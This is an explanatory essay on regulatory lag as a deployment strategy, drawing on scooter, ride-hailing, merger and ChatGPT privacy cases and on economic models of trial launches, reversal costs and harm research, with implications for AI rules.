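# Regulatory lag as a deployment strategy, and what it means for AI safety rules

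## What is regulatory lag, and when does using it count as a strategy?

Regulatory lag is the time between a product's launch and the point when lawmakers have written rules for it, regulators have enforced them and courts have upheld them. Almost every new product experiences some lag. Some firms use this lag as a strategy by launching while the law is missing, unclear or unenforced and counting on being too established to stop by the time officials respond.

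A small example is Bird Rides, a startup that put electric scooters on the pavements of Santa Monica, California, in September 2017. It had a business licence for an administrative office but none for renting out scooters on public streets. According to the City of Santa Monica's *City Attorney Files Criminal Complaint Against Illegal Business Operations by Bird Rides* (2017), city staff warned the company repeatedly and issued citations, but Bird carried on, so the city attorney filed criminal charges. Bird argued that the vendor permits in question apply to food trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times column *The Bird electric scooter conundrum* (2018). In February 2018 Bird pleaded no contest, agreed to pay more than $300,000 in fines and promised to get the licences, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. By then people were riding the scooters in place of cars, buses and bikes, and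 the settlement did not require Bird to leave.

### Three delays

Regulatory lag is the sum of three delays, and different people control each of them.

The rule-making delay runs from a product's arrival until a legislature or agency adopts a rule that covers it. Legislators and agency officials control this delay, although firms can lobby to extend it. For example, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no definition of general-purpose AI, because its drafters had in mind systems built for specific purposes (Verfassungsblog, *The EU's Pacing Problem*, 2023). ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and negotiators were still disputing how to treat such models in the final weeks of 2023. The wait continues after adoption. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates from which the amended Act's main requirements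 for high-risk systems apply.

The enforcement delay is the time an authority takes to act once a rule covers the product. Regulators and prosecutors control it, within the limits of their budgets and jurisdiction. The court delay begins when the firm challenges the authority's action. Judges set the timetable, but the firm decides whether to do so and on how many grounds, so it has more direct control over this delay than over any other.

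Regulatory lag can be long even when the rule-making delay is zero. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied for more than four years when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Italy's data-protection authority imposed an emergency ban four months later and lifted it in April 2023, but did not issue its €15 million fine until November 2024. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court ruled only that the Italian authority had lost jurisdiction once Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The fine came 23 months after launch and the annulment 16 months after that, and the legal question is still open.

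The authority had more effect than the dates alone suggest. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that within weeks of the 2023 ban, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. The lag before a regulator changes a product can be much shorter than the lag before anybody knows what the law requires, so it matters which one a firm is counting on.

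### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

These delays stem from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law and regulators can respond. Larry Downes wrote in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption* that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Academic work on the problem under that name goes back to the Pacing Project at Arizona State University and to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a volume that Marchant, Allenby and Herkert edited in 2011.

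Gary Marchant's chapter in that volume offers two explanations for the gap. One is that lawmakers write statutes as though the facts won't change. The US Congress, for instance, tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no provision for a new one, although the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. The other is that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down in recent decades, so the gap would have grown even if technology had not sped up. Adoption is also faster, and a product can now spread widely before most legislatures could hold hearings on it. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, according to Verfassungsblog's article.

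Not everyone regards this as a problem, and Downes was mostly cheerful about it. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on a blog that opposes most technology regulation, argues that scholars who lament the gap seldom offer a detailed plan for closing it. It adds that new technology strengthens governments as well as their challengers, and that societies have usually adapted by improvising. This is a fair answer to fatalism, but improvising takes time, and a firm that plans around regulatory lag needs only that delay.

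In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge had already explained why lost time is hard to make up. He argued that controlling a technology takes both knowledge of its harms and the power to change it, and that the two seldom coincide. A young technology is easy to alter, but its effects become visible only after people have deployed it at scale and adjusted their habits to it. By then, investors, workers and customers have a stake in keeping it as it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, to the 1960s and 1970s, chiefly to nuclear power and air and water pollution, and to the longer history of the car. The obstacle Collingridge identified can be described as a reversal cost, meaning what society and the firm lose by withdrawing a product once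 people depend on it.

The same article argues that four decades of experience refute the literal reading of the dilemma, under which control would be impossible. Regulators cleaned up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road, partly because the pollutants came from combustion, which chemists understood. Failures in nuclear power and civil aviation were less predictable, but engineers built in layers of redundancy, and a limited number of competent operators ran the systems. Control has gone worse where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people react to the technology, or where the capability is diffuse and loosely defined. General-purpose AI seems to have all three features, which is a reason to be cautious about using cars as a precedent. Late control also counts as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible,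 as the article acknowledges.

### Regulatory entrepreneurship

The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma exist whether or not firms think about them. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, by the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry (2017), is about firms that do. It defines regulatory entrepreneurship as going into a business whose plan depends significantly on getting the law changed. Ordinary corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal and profitable. Carmakers, for example, have long lobbied against fuel-efficiency standards, but they didn't start out needing a change in the law to sell cars.

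Pollman and Barry describe three tactics, and Uber, their main example, used all of them. One is to operate in a legal grey area, real or manufactured. Officials who wrote an old rule cannot have had a new business model in mind, so a firm can argue that the rule was never meant to apply to it. Bird's remark about food trucks is an example. In a 2016 draft of their article, they quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen passing on a lawyer's advice that regulators would quarrel over who had authority over bitcoin, and that the investors' job was to "sneak through the fight".

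Another tactic is to grow "too big to ban". The fantasy-sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel each spent more than $100 million on television advertising while their legality was in doubt. When New York's attorney general concluded in 2015 that they were breaking the law, both responded by citing their hundreds of thousands of customers in the state. Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, explained the reasoning in a comment on the home-rental company Airbnb. Before anybody could stop Airbnb, he said, incumbents would have to react, officials would have to debate, draft, amend and pass rules, and somebody would then have to enforce them. He argued that this would probably take longer than Airbnb needed to become a viable global business, and that by then the majority would have come to support it.

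The remaining tactic is to turn users into a political force. In 2015 Airbnb spent $8.4 million fighting Proposition F, a San Francisco ballot measure to restrict short-term rentals. More than 2,000 volunteers knocked on about 285,000 doors, and voters rejected the measure by ten percentage points.

These tactics work best for businesses that can add users quickly at little cost, such as software companies but not advertising agencies. The firm also needs frequent contact with its users. Its supporters need to include both affluent people, whose preferences influence legislators most, and people of modest means, whose stories win sympathy. Startups have an advantage because they have little existing business to put at risk and their investors tolerate years of losses.

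The law matters just as much. A company may risk a modest fine, but in some US states running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony that can send people to prison, and mobile-payment firms have been noticeably more careful. City and state rules are easier to change than national ones, since a firm can choose where to fight first and can survive losing in some places. Politicians also respond more readily than judges to large numbers of users. The music-sharing service Napster and the television-streaming service Aereo were both sued under national copyright law in the federal courts, and both went bankrupt. Still, Pollman and Barry observe that a company in court benefits from dragging out the case, because it can use the time to add users and lobby for a new law.

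*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* does not treat the practice as wrong in itself. Some rules, such as certain occupational licences and zoning restrictions, give a small group a large benefit at a small cost to everybody else, and a firm that profits from breaking such a rule may be the only one with a reason to fight it. The paper's own summary on the Oxford law faculty's blog, which has the same title, adds that these firms will generally use their political power for their own interests, whether or not the public gains.

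### Telling a strategy from a head start

In regulatory arbitrage, the parties change the form of a transaction but not its substance so that lighter rules apply, as when a lender writes up a loan as a sale. The arbitrageur seeks the best treatment available under existing law, whereas a regulatory entrepreneur expects the law to change.

Exploiting regulatory lag also differs from regulatory entrepreneurship, since a company can do either without the other. Hyperloop Technologies, which proposed to send passengers through vacuum tubes, knew it would need new law and put a former presidential campaign manager on its board. But it couldn't run such a system before getting the right of way, so delay was of no use to it. Conversely, a firm may exploit the lag without wanting to change the law, if the fines are low enough to pay as they come and the profits in the meantime are high enough.

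In ordinary early entry, a firm sells something new and the law turns out to matter later. Pollman and Barry's borderline case is Federal Express, which did not start out planning to change the law. It began in 1971 by trying to work within the existing air-cargo rules, found that it could not, lobbied hard for deregulation from 1976 and got it in 1977.

A firm uses regulatory lag as a strategy if it knows of the legal gap or conflict, expects the response to be slow, and plans around that delay. Warnings, citations and legal advice can show that the firm knew. Expectation and planning are harder to document because the evidence is usually in internal forecasts, launch schedules, executives' messages or budgets that set money aside for fines. On the city's account, Bird knew of the conflict once the citations arrived, but the claim that it expected Santa Monica to be slow and chose its launch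 accordingly is a guess. Wong's remark about Airbnb describes both the expectation and the plan, but it is an investor's analysis, not a company document.

A firm's gain from regulatory delay doesn't show that it meant to exploit the delay. Every successful new product gains from the delay, including those whose makers never thought about regulation. Officials can also cause it without any help. The Commission left general-purpose models out of its 2021 draft, and no AI company needed to arrange that. Nor does failure show that a firm had no such strategy, since it can plan carefully around slow courts and still fail like Napster.

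The Italian ChatGPT case shows how one act can support opposite readings. PPC Land describes a "playbook" in which a foreign company launches without a European base, waits through the early orders, and then sets up a subsidiary in a favourable country before any decision becomes final. OpenAI's moves fit that sequence, but Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary lists the European base among the achievements of regulators' pressure. The dates are compatible with a plan to escape the Italian authority, belated compliance, or some of each, and they cannot show what OpenAI expected in November 2022. Pollman and Barry have the same difficulty with their own examples, conceding that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is deliberately breaking the law. They therefore make the weaker claim that such companies read the law in their own favour and care little whether that reading is correct.

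### Terms for the legal response

Lawmakers who want to reduce the reward for launching early can act at different moments. A pre-deployment duty is a legal obligation that a firm must meet before it releases a system or puts it to use. For example, the drafts of the AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to assess their own conformity before going to market. After-the-fact liability is payment or another sanction that a court or regulator imposes once harm has occurred, usually under a rule that already existed when the firm acted. Retroactive liability applies a new rule to conduct that took place before the rule existed, which raises questions of fairness.

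Lawmakers can also make early launch more attractive, sometimes without meaning to. A transitional exemption, often called grandfathering, spares products already on the market from a new rule, either temporarily or permanently. Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, can remove state or city rules before a national rule is ready to replace them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A developer can use a frontier model for its own research and coding for months in this way, and a duty that begins only at public release does not apply to that use.

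## Why can it pay to launch before the rules arrive?

A firm that is considering a launch into a legal gap can compare what it expects to earn with what it expects to pay. The value of launching early is roughly:

profit during the gap + (chance of a favourable law × later profit) − (chance of a sanction × discounted size of the sanction)

Suppose a product would earn a firm $20 million a year for four years before the authorities respond, and the firm then faces a 50% chance of a $60 million fine. The firm would earn $80 million against an expected fine of $30 million, for an expected gain of $50 million. At the same odds, and ignoring discounting and later profit, the fine would have to exceed $160 million to deter the firm.

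Each extra year of regulatory lag adds $20 million in profit, which raises the fine needed to deter the firm by $40 million. Delay also makes the fine cheaper in today's money. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the four years of profit are worth about $63 million at launch, and a fine paid at the end of year four has to exceed about $186 million to deter the firm. If appeals postpone payment to the end of year seven, the fine has to exceed about $247 million, even if the firm earns nothing more in the meantime. A firm can therefore gain from the delay that appeals cause, even when it expects to lose the case.

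Later profit raises the fine needed for deterrence further. If launching early makes a favourable law 25 percentage points more likely, and that law would be worth $100 million to the firm, the gain rises by $25 million and the deterrent fine by $50 million. Only the increase in probability counts, because a firm that waited could also benefit from a law that was coming anyway. If the firm's users also press politicians enough to halve the chance of a sanction from 50% to 25%, the undiscounted fine needed for deterrence doubles to $320 million, which a startup may be unable to pay.

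Some companies compare the revenue from a risky practice with the likely penalties. Internal Meta documents put revenue from legally risky scam advertisements at $3.5 billion every six months and expected penalties at up to $1 billion. The figures come from Reuters reporting reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta says the documents present a selective view.

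The chance of a sanction is harder to estimate than its size, as an EU merger case shows. In August 2021 the gene-sequencing company Illumina completed its purchase of Grail, which develops cancer tests, while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. EU merger rules require companies to wait for approval, and in July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina about €432 million, the maximum. According to MedTech Dive, the Commission accused Illumina of weighing the risk of a fine against the fee for abandoning the deal, and of considering the profits it could make even if it later had to sell Grail. Illumina replied that the deal would have expired before the Commission could decide, and that nothing prevented the deal from closing in the US.

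In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission had never had jurisdiction. Three days later the Commission withdrew the fine and its other decisions in the case, according to its *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024). No court had ruled on the accusation by then. But Illumina had already spun Grail off under the Commission's order, and a shareholder revolt over the purchase had forced out Illumina's chair. Withdrawing the fine did not undo these consequences, which the simple sum leaves out.

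### When should a regulator allow a trial?

A regulator's calculation is different, because a launch is often the only way to find out how harmful a product is. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) analyses the regulator's choice in a two-period model.

In the model, θ is the product's effect on social welfare per period, including the firm's own profit. At the start, nobody knows θ, and the regulator knows only how likely each value is. The regulator can block the product, which gives everybody zero, or allow it. If the firm launches, the first period reveals θ. The regulator can then leave the product on the market for a second period, which counts n times as much as the first, or order the firm to withdraw it at a reversal cost of k.

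Once θ is public, the regulator orders withdrawal only if the harm still to come is larger than k. A product that does some harm, but less than k, stays on the market. In hindsight the regulator should have blocked it, but withdrawing it at this point would be worse than leaving it on the market.

The expected welfare from allowing the launch is:

W = E[θ] + n × [1 − G(−k/n)] × E[θ | θ ≥ −k/n] − k × G(−k/n)

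E[θ] is the average effect in the first period. The middle term is the second-period welfare from products that stay. The last term is the expected cost of withdrawals, where G(−k/n) is the probability that the product turns out bad enough to withdraw. If the firm wants to launch, the regulator should block the product at the start only when the average effect is negative and k is above a threshold.

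Suppose a product changes welfare by +10 per period with probability 0.4 and by −10 with probability 0.6, and that two periods count equally. The average effect is −2 per period, so a regulator that looked only at the average would block the product. But a trial in the first period reveals which kind of product it is. A good product stays and adds 10 in the second period, which adds 4 in expectation. The regulator withdraws a bad product as long as the welfare loss from withdrawal, k, is below 10, and this reduces welfare by 0.6k in expectation. The trial's expected value is then −2 + 4 − 0.6k, or 2 − 0.6k.

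| Reversal cost k | What happens to a bad product | Expected welfare from allowing the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Regulator withdraws it | 2 |
| 3.33 | Regulator withdraws it | 0 |
| 5 | Regulator withdraws it | −1 |
| 9 | Regulator withdraws it | −3.4 |
| 10 or more | It stays on the market | −4 |

The trial is worthwhile only if k is at most 3.33. If k is between 3.33 and 10, the regulator would still withdraw a bad product, but it would have done better to block the launch. If k is 10 or more, the regulator leaves even a bad product on the market, so what it learns from the trial doesn't change its decision. Expected welfare is then −2 in each period, or −4 in total.

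Ottaviani and Wickelgren also show that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for a trial. If the two outcomes in the example were +25 and −20, the average would still be −2, but the threshold for k would rise from 3.33 to 13.3. This is a serious argument for letting unfamiliar products launch, because people can learn more from a trial when they know less about the product. But the argument depends on the regulator being able to act on what it learns.

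Regulatory lag weakens the argument, because a slow response lengthens the first period and leaves less of the product's life for the second. Even with free reversal, a trial in the original example is worth −1 if the second period counts for a quarter as much as the first, and it breaks even only if the second period counts for half as much. Lag can also prevent the regulator from deciding first. Where no rule requires approval, the firm launches whatever the value of k, and society gets the −4 along with the 2.

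### Why a firm might make reversal expensive

So far k has been a fixed property of the product, but in an extension of the model, the firm chooses k after the regulator allows the launch. First-period profit is highest at a particular level of k, and a higher or lower k reduces it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that the firm will choose a higher k than is best for society.

In the same example, suppose the firm earns 8 per period whether the product is good or bad, and the most profitable design has a k of 3. The regulator allows the trial, which has an expected welfare of 0.2. The firm can expect 8 in the first period and another 8 with probability 0.4, minus a 0.6 chance of paying 3 for withdrawal, which comes to 9.4. If it could raise k to 10, the regulator would never withdraw the product and the firm would earn 16. The firm would therefore give up as much as 6.6 of its first-period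 profit to raise k to 10. Expected welfare would fall to −4, minus whatever the firm spent on raising k, so a regulator that anticipated this would block the launch.

The firm's chosen k is above the socially best level, but it may be no higher than ordinary business reasons would produce. Raising k makes withdrawal less likely but more damaging if it happens anyway, so a firm that expects to have to withdraw may prefer to keep k low. A high reversal cost is therefore weak evidence that a firm set out to create one.

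Whether a firm gains by raising the cost of withdrawal depends on who bears it. In the basic model the firm bears all of k, and the regulator counts that loss as part of social welfare. A regulator that cared only about consumers would ignore a cost that fell entirely on the firm, so the firm would gain nothing by raising it. If withdrawal also hurts outsiders, the firm has a reason to raise the part that they would bear. This fits the "too big to ban" tactic, since a company has a stronger case with legislators when it can point to customers who would lose a service than when it talks about its own wasted investment.

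Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 shows how integration and data can raise k. The European Commission approved the deal partly because it thought combining the two services would be technically difficult and matching their users' accounts harder still. The matching proved feasible, and the Commission fined Facebook for giving it inaccurate information. Facebook later integrated the platforms, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren cite the simultaneous failure of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in October 2021 as a sign of how far the integration had gone. Separating the companies would now cost more than blocking the merger would have, although the outage isn't evidence that Facebook integrated them to make separation harder.

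Users are another source of k, even when the software is easy to replace. In March 2026, after a dispute over military uses of AI, the US Defense Department designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the military had six months to phase out Anthropic's model, Claude, which many of its platforms already used. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some users delayed the switch and that recertifying systems could take months. This difficulty seems to have grown out of ordinary use, and Anthropic's chief executive said he had been discussing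 a smooth transition with the Pentagon.

Jobs work in much the same way, since people who earn their living through a product lose income when it disappears.

A regulator can sometimes keep k low while it decides. After Illumina closed the Grail deal, the Commission ordered it to run Grail as a separate business, barred the companies from sharing most confidential information and told Grail to prepare for a possible sale. The Commission ordered Illumina to undo the purchase in October 2023, and the spin-off took about eight months. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also cite Kwoka and Valletti (2021), who surveyed historical break-ups and dispute the view that undoing an old merger is always too expensive. Some claims that a product can no longer be withdrawn probably deserve the same scepticism.

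A release can change the rules even if no one comes to depend on the new technology. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a regulator chooses the market's rules after seeing which technologies are available. In 43% to 53% of releases, the rules that had been best before the release were no longer best after it. Sometimes the mere possibility that a player might use the new technology led the regulator to change the rules, and one player gained at the other's expense even though neither ended up using it. These results come from simulations in which the regulator responds at once, so they describe a different way to gain influence than launching before a slow regulator acts.

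### When the threat of reversal deters useful products

One response to weak late control is to threaten firms with reversal more often, but Ottaviani and Wickelgren argue that this threat can keep useful products off the market. This "chilling effect", as they call it, arises when much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm.

Suppose a product is worth +10 per period to society with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, while the firm earns 1 per period either way and the withdrawal cost k is 6. With later review, society would expect to gain 9.2 from a launch. The firm would expect to earn 1 in the first period and 0.7 in the second, minus an expected withdrawal cost of 1.8. Because this is a loss of 0.1, the firm doesn't launch, and society gets nothing.

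The regulator could promise never to revisit its approval. The firm would then launch and expected welfare would be 8, even though some bad products would stay on the market. Compensation would be better, because a payment of slightly more than 0.1 would persuade the firm to launch while preserving the regulator's option to withdraw approval. If compensation isn't possible, the regulator might commit to a more lenient standard for withdrawal, but outsiders can hardly check which standard a regulator is applying, whereas they can easily see whether it has reversed an approval.

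The chilling effect is less of a worry with the firms most likely to exploit regulatory lag. It can occur only if, when reversal is free, the firm expects to gain less from the launch than society does. A firm that keeps most of the gains and passes the harms on to others usually expects to gain more than society does, so the threat of reversal is unlikely to stop a launch that society would want. But applying the same tough rule to every firm could still deter one whose product is very useful but only modestly profitable.

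Later review can also improve a firm's conduct. If the firm learns the product's true effect and the regulator doesn't, the firm may behave better to convince the regulator that the product is worth keeping. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that this may explain WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages, which reduced misinformation. Review has this effect only when the versions of a product that are better for society are also more profitable. If the harmful versions earn the most, their makers have the most to gain from looking harmless, so the regulator can learn little from good conduct.

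Few withdrawals might mean that firms behaved well, that useful products never launched, or that withdrawing a product had become too expensive.

### Who looks for the harm?

In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the regulator can block a product at the start, and if it doesn't, it automatically learns the truth about the product's harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) drops both assumptions. To represent the pacing problem, its regulator can act only after the product reaches the market, and somebody has to pay to find out about the harm.

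The firm divides a fixed amount of resources between developing the product and studying its possible harms. If it spends a share p on harm research, it discovers the harm with probability p and the result becomes public. The remaining 1 − p goes into development, so more harm research means a smaller chance of having a product to sell. Figueroa and colleagues cite OpenAI as an example of this tension. It promised 20% of its computing resources to a team on long-term risks, did not deliver them and later disbanded the team.

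If the product reaches the market and its harm is still unknown, the regulator can investigate at a cost or try to ban the product without proof. If someone has proved the harm, the regulator can either ban the product or allow it and fine the firm. It can't fine the firm without proof, and the fine can't exceed the firm's profit. The law sets the scale of fines, the regulator's budget for investigations and how easily it can ban a product without proof.

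An ideal planner, who counted profits and consumers' interests equally, would give most of the work of investigating harms to whichever side it would burden less, the regulator or the firm. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that regulators should do most of it in aerospace, where innovation needs scarce talent and capital and the methods for assessing harm are well established. They suggest the opposite for digital platforms, where regulators find harms hard to assess and firms can study them without much reducing their chances of success. Where the burden would be heavy for both, as in gene editing, the two should share the work.

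The rules that make the regulator behave efficiently leave the firm with no reason to study harm. For example, a product might earn the firm 1 and give consumers a benefit of 1 before any harm, for a total of 2. If the average harm is 1.2 and nobody knows the actual harm, an efficient regulator leaves the product on the market and the firm keeps its profit of 1. If the firm does the research and finds a harm of 0.5, it still earns at most 1. If it finds a harm of 1.5, it has to pay a fine of at least 0.5, and if it finds a harm of 3, the regulator bans the product. Research can lower the firm's profit but can't raise it, so the firm does better not to do it.

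If the average harm is 2.2, an efficient regulator bans the product unless somebody shows that the harm is small. But the regulator cares about consumers and not about the firm's profit, so it investigates too little when its default is a ban. The model corrects this by letting the regulator collect the firm's entire profit as a fine whenever it allows the product, which gives it a reason to look for products worth keeping. The firm then earns nothing whether the product is allowed or banned, so it is indifferent to research on the harm, which a default ban should otherwise encourage.

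Lawmakers can get the firm to do the research only by making the regulator less efficient. They can permit bans without proof and keep fines below the maximum. A firm that shows the harm is limited can then keep selling its product and keep some of its profit. Lawmakers may also have to restrict the regulator's budget, since a firm has less reason to investigate if the regulator will probably do it. When the average harm is no larger than the consumers' benefit, no combination of these tools works, because the regulator leaves the product on the market anyway.

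Even when distorting the regulator's decisions would induce a firm to research harm, the distortion may not be justified. In a numerical example where profit and consumer benefit both equal 1, the ideal planner would have the firm spend 34% to 40% of its resources on harm research when the average harm is between 1.22 and 1.49. The best rules available in practice induce no research in that range, because doing so would distort the regulator's decisions too much. At an average harm of 1.65, research spending under the best rules jumps to 38%, compared with an ideal of 43%. These percentages depend on the assumed distribution of harm, but the jump shows why a rule that encourages research on very dangerous products may not encourage any on moderately harmful ones.

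Competition reduces each firm's harm research. Figueroa and colleagues add a second firm that competes for the whole market, so spending resources on studying harm also makes a firm more likely to lose to its rival. In one of their examples, a firm without competitors would put 47.5% of its resources into harm research. When effort largely determines who wins, each of two competitors puts in nothing. When luck matters much more, each puts in about 31%, and since either firm's research becomes public, the chance that at least one discovers the harm is 52%. Competition can therefore produce more knowledge in total, even more than is efficient.

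### What the models leave out

Both models leave out parts of regulatory lag. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the regulator learns the product's effect perfectly after one period and can order withdrawal at once, with no appeals, lobbying or lawsuits for damages. The model also assumes that harm stops when the product is withdrawn, so its formula overstates the appeal of a trial if the damage continues. Figueroa and colleagues assume that the firm can't hide what it finds, which is generous to firms, and that a product is hard to modify once its harm is identified. Software is often easier to change, so a regulator may be able to demand a repair, while the regulator in their model has to choose between a fine and a ban.

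They also acknowledge that technologies with "emergent capabilities", where breakthroughs come suddenly as developers scale up, may break one of their technical assumptions. The model could then have several outcomes instead of one, and its predictions about how much research an AI developer would do into harms would be less reliable.

For simplicity, Figueroa and colleagues set both profits and harm to zero while the regulator investigates. This omission matters most here because a real firm usually keeps selling during an investigation, and in the launch calculation at the start those sales were worth $80 million. Including these profits in the model would give the firm one more reason to leave the harm for somebody else to find, since slower discovery would mean more years of profit.

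## What did ride-hailing firms do, and did it work?

Ride-hailing is the best-documented case of firms launching before governments could respond. Uber published its reasoning at the time, many of its internal messages later leaked, and ride-hailing firms entered so many American cities and states that researchers could compare the results.

American cities have long regulated taxis closely. Many cap the number of cabs, set fares, and require commercial insurance, vehicle inspections and fingerprint checks of drivers. When Uber began service in May 2010, it avoided most of these rules by connecting passengers with licensed limousine drivers. In 2012 two competitors in San Francisco, Lyft and Sidecar, began letting people without a professional licence carry passengers in their own cars. Fares were low and riders liked the service, but taxi law did not provide for it.

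### The bet in Uber's white paper

At first Uber stayed out of the unlicensed market. On April 12, 2013, its co-founder Travis Kalanick posted *Principled Innovation*, a white paper explaining why Uber was about to enter it (Uber, 2013). Uber complained that regulators in most cities had chosen not to act against unlicensed drivers, and that it had lost ground by holding back. It said Lyft and Sidecar were betting both that Uber would be too cautious to follow them and that most regulators would be unable to stop them before they had "a critical mass of consumer support".

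Uber then announced that it would launch in a city if a competitor had operated there for 30 days without direct enforcement against its drivers, which Uber would treat as "tacit approval." It would stay out if officials had enforced the law clearly and consistently within those 30 days. Where the rules were unclear, Uber promised insurance of at least $1 million per incident and background checks stricter than any local regulator required.

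Thirty days is a short time for a city to find out who the drivers are, take legal advice and decide which agency is responsible, so silence over that period is weak evidence that officials approved. Uber's rule depended on this delay in enforcement, because it let the company launch even where a law existed, as long as nobody had applied it yet. It also meant that a city that hesitated over one company would soon have to deal with two.

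The white paper is much better evidence of Uber's strategy than of its competitors'. It shows that Uber knew of the legal conflict and scheduled its launches around regulators' inaction, but its account of what Lyft and Sidecar were thinking comes from a competitor. It also suggests a more sympathetic reading of Uber's decision. Uber had been more careful than its competitors in using licensed drivers, and it was losing customers because officials had let the others operate without them. Weak enforcement can therefore draw in firms that would otherwise have waited.

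In California the strategy worked within months. In September 2013 the state's Public Utilities Commission created a new legal category, the "transportation network company", with its own rules on insurance and background checks.

### From city councils to state legislatures

Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019) found in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition* that 90% of the American launches of UberX, Uber's low-cost service, up to the end of 2015 took place between the summers of 2013 and 2015. They also interviewed Uber managers and city officials. A launch team usually spent about eight weeks setting up in a city, though it could take as little as four days. The team typically didn't ask the local government for permission. One regional manager said in December 2014 that Uber had never considered the political strength of local taxi companies when choosing cities, and that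 by then it expected hostility everywhere anyway.

When officials objected, the companies replied that taxi law didn't apply to them because they were technology firms that matched drivers with riders. Paik and colleagues studied 174 cities and found that 62 of them (36%) banned the service soon after Uber arrived. They counted as bans both cease-and-desist letters followed by fines or arrests and new rules so demanding that at least one company left.

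When a city ordered the companies out, Lyft tended to leave. Uber had more money for appeals and often stayed, gaining riders while the case went on. Staying didn't technically break the promise in the white paper, which covered only cities that had acted against a competitor first, but it shows that a ban mattered little to Uber once it had launched in a city.

Paik and colleagues also found that cities with long-serving mayors were more likely to ban the service. For an average city, the probability of a ban was about 4.4 percentage points higher for each extra term the mayor had won. They argue that a mayor with little to fear at the next election is freer to side with the taxi companies against riders. The link between tenure and bans was weaker in large cities and where unemployment was high. The explanation is plausible but not proved, because long-serving mayors may differ in other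 ways and the main analysis covers only 149 cities.

*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) reports that 64 cities enacted 130 bans from 2009 to 2019. But *Uber Über Regulation* found that regulators approved ride-hailing in 77.5% of the 40 largest American cities, although established interest groups limited acceptance somewhat.

Fighting one city after another was still expensive, so from late 2014 the companies concentrated on state legislatures, which could legalise the service throughout a state and override local rules. They joined the American Legislative Exchange Council, where companies and mostly conservative state legislators write model bills, and drafted one for ride-hailing in December 2014. In March 2015 they agreed a standard level of cover with car insurers, who then lobbied for the bill as well. By 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states, and Uber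 and Lyft together had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined.

In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, upheld a fingerprint requirement for drivers, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left the city. A year later the Texas legislature overrode local rules with a state law that didn't require fingerprints, and both companies came back.

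The National League of Cities reported that 37 states had overridden local ride-hailing rules to some degree by early 2017. *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by the workers' advocacy group National Employment Law Project, lists poorer access for disabled passengers and damage to public transport among the harms. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) examined Uber's fights in cities, states and courts, and found that the main political division was between Uber and the existing industry. Drivers and passengers had interests that didn't coincide with either side's.

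### How closely did states follow the industry's bill?

By 2019 every state except Oregon had passed a ride-hailing law, and there were 86 such laws in all. Wen (2024), in *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy*, used software to compare their meaning with that of the industry's model bill. The average similarity was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The score measures similarity of meaning, not the share of the bill that legislators copied. Some similarity would exist without any copying, because all ride-hailing laws have to deal with drivers, insurance and vehicles.

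Wen compared states to estimate how much closer a state's laws came to the model bill when the number of ride-hailing lobbyists rose from the average to an unusually high level, two standard deviations above it. The size of the change depended on whether legislators had other sources of information.

| Other source of information | Increase in similarity when the source was absent or average | Increase when it was present or high |
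|---|---|---|
| Public hearing on ride-hailing | 294% | 9% |
| Well-paid, well-staffed legislature | 152% | 29% |
| Local press coverage of regulation | 172% | 38% |
| Lobbyists for taxi companies | 227% | 195% |

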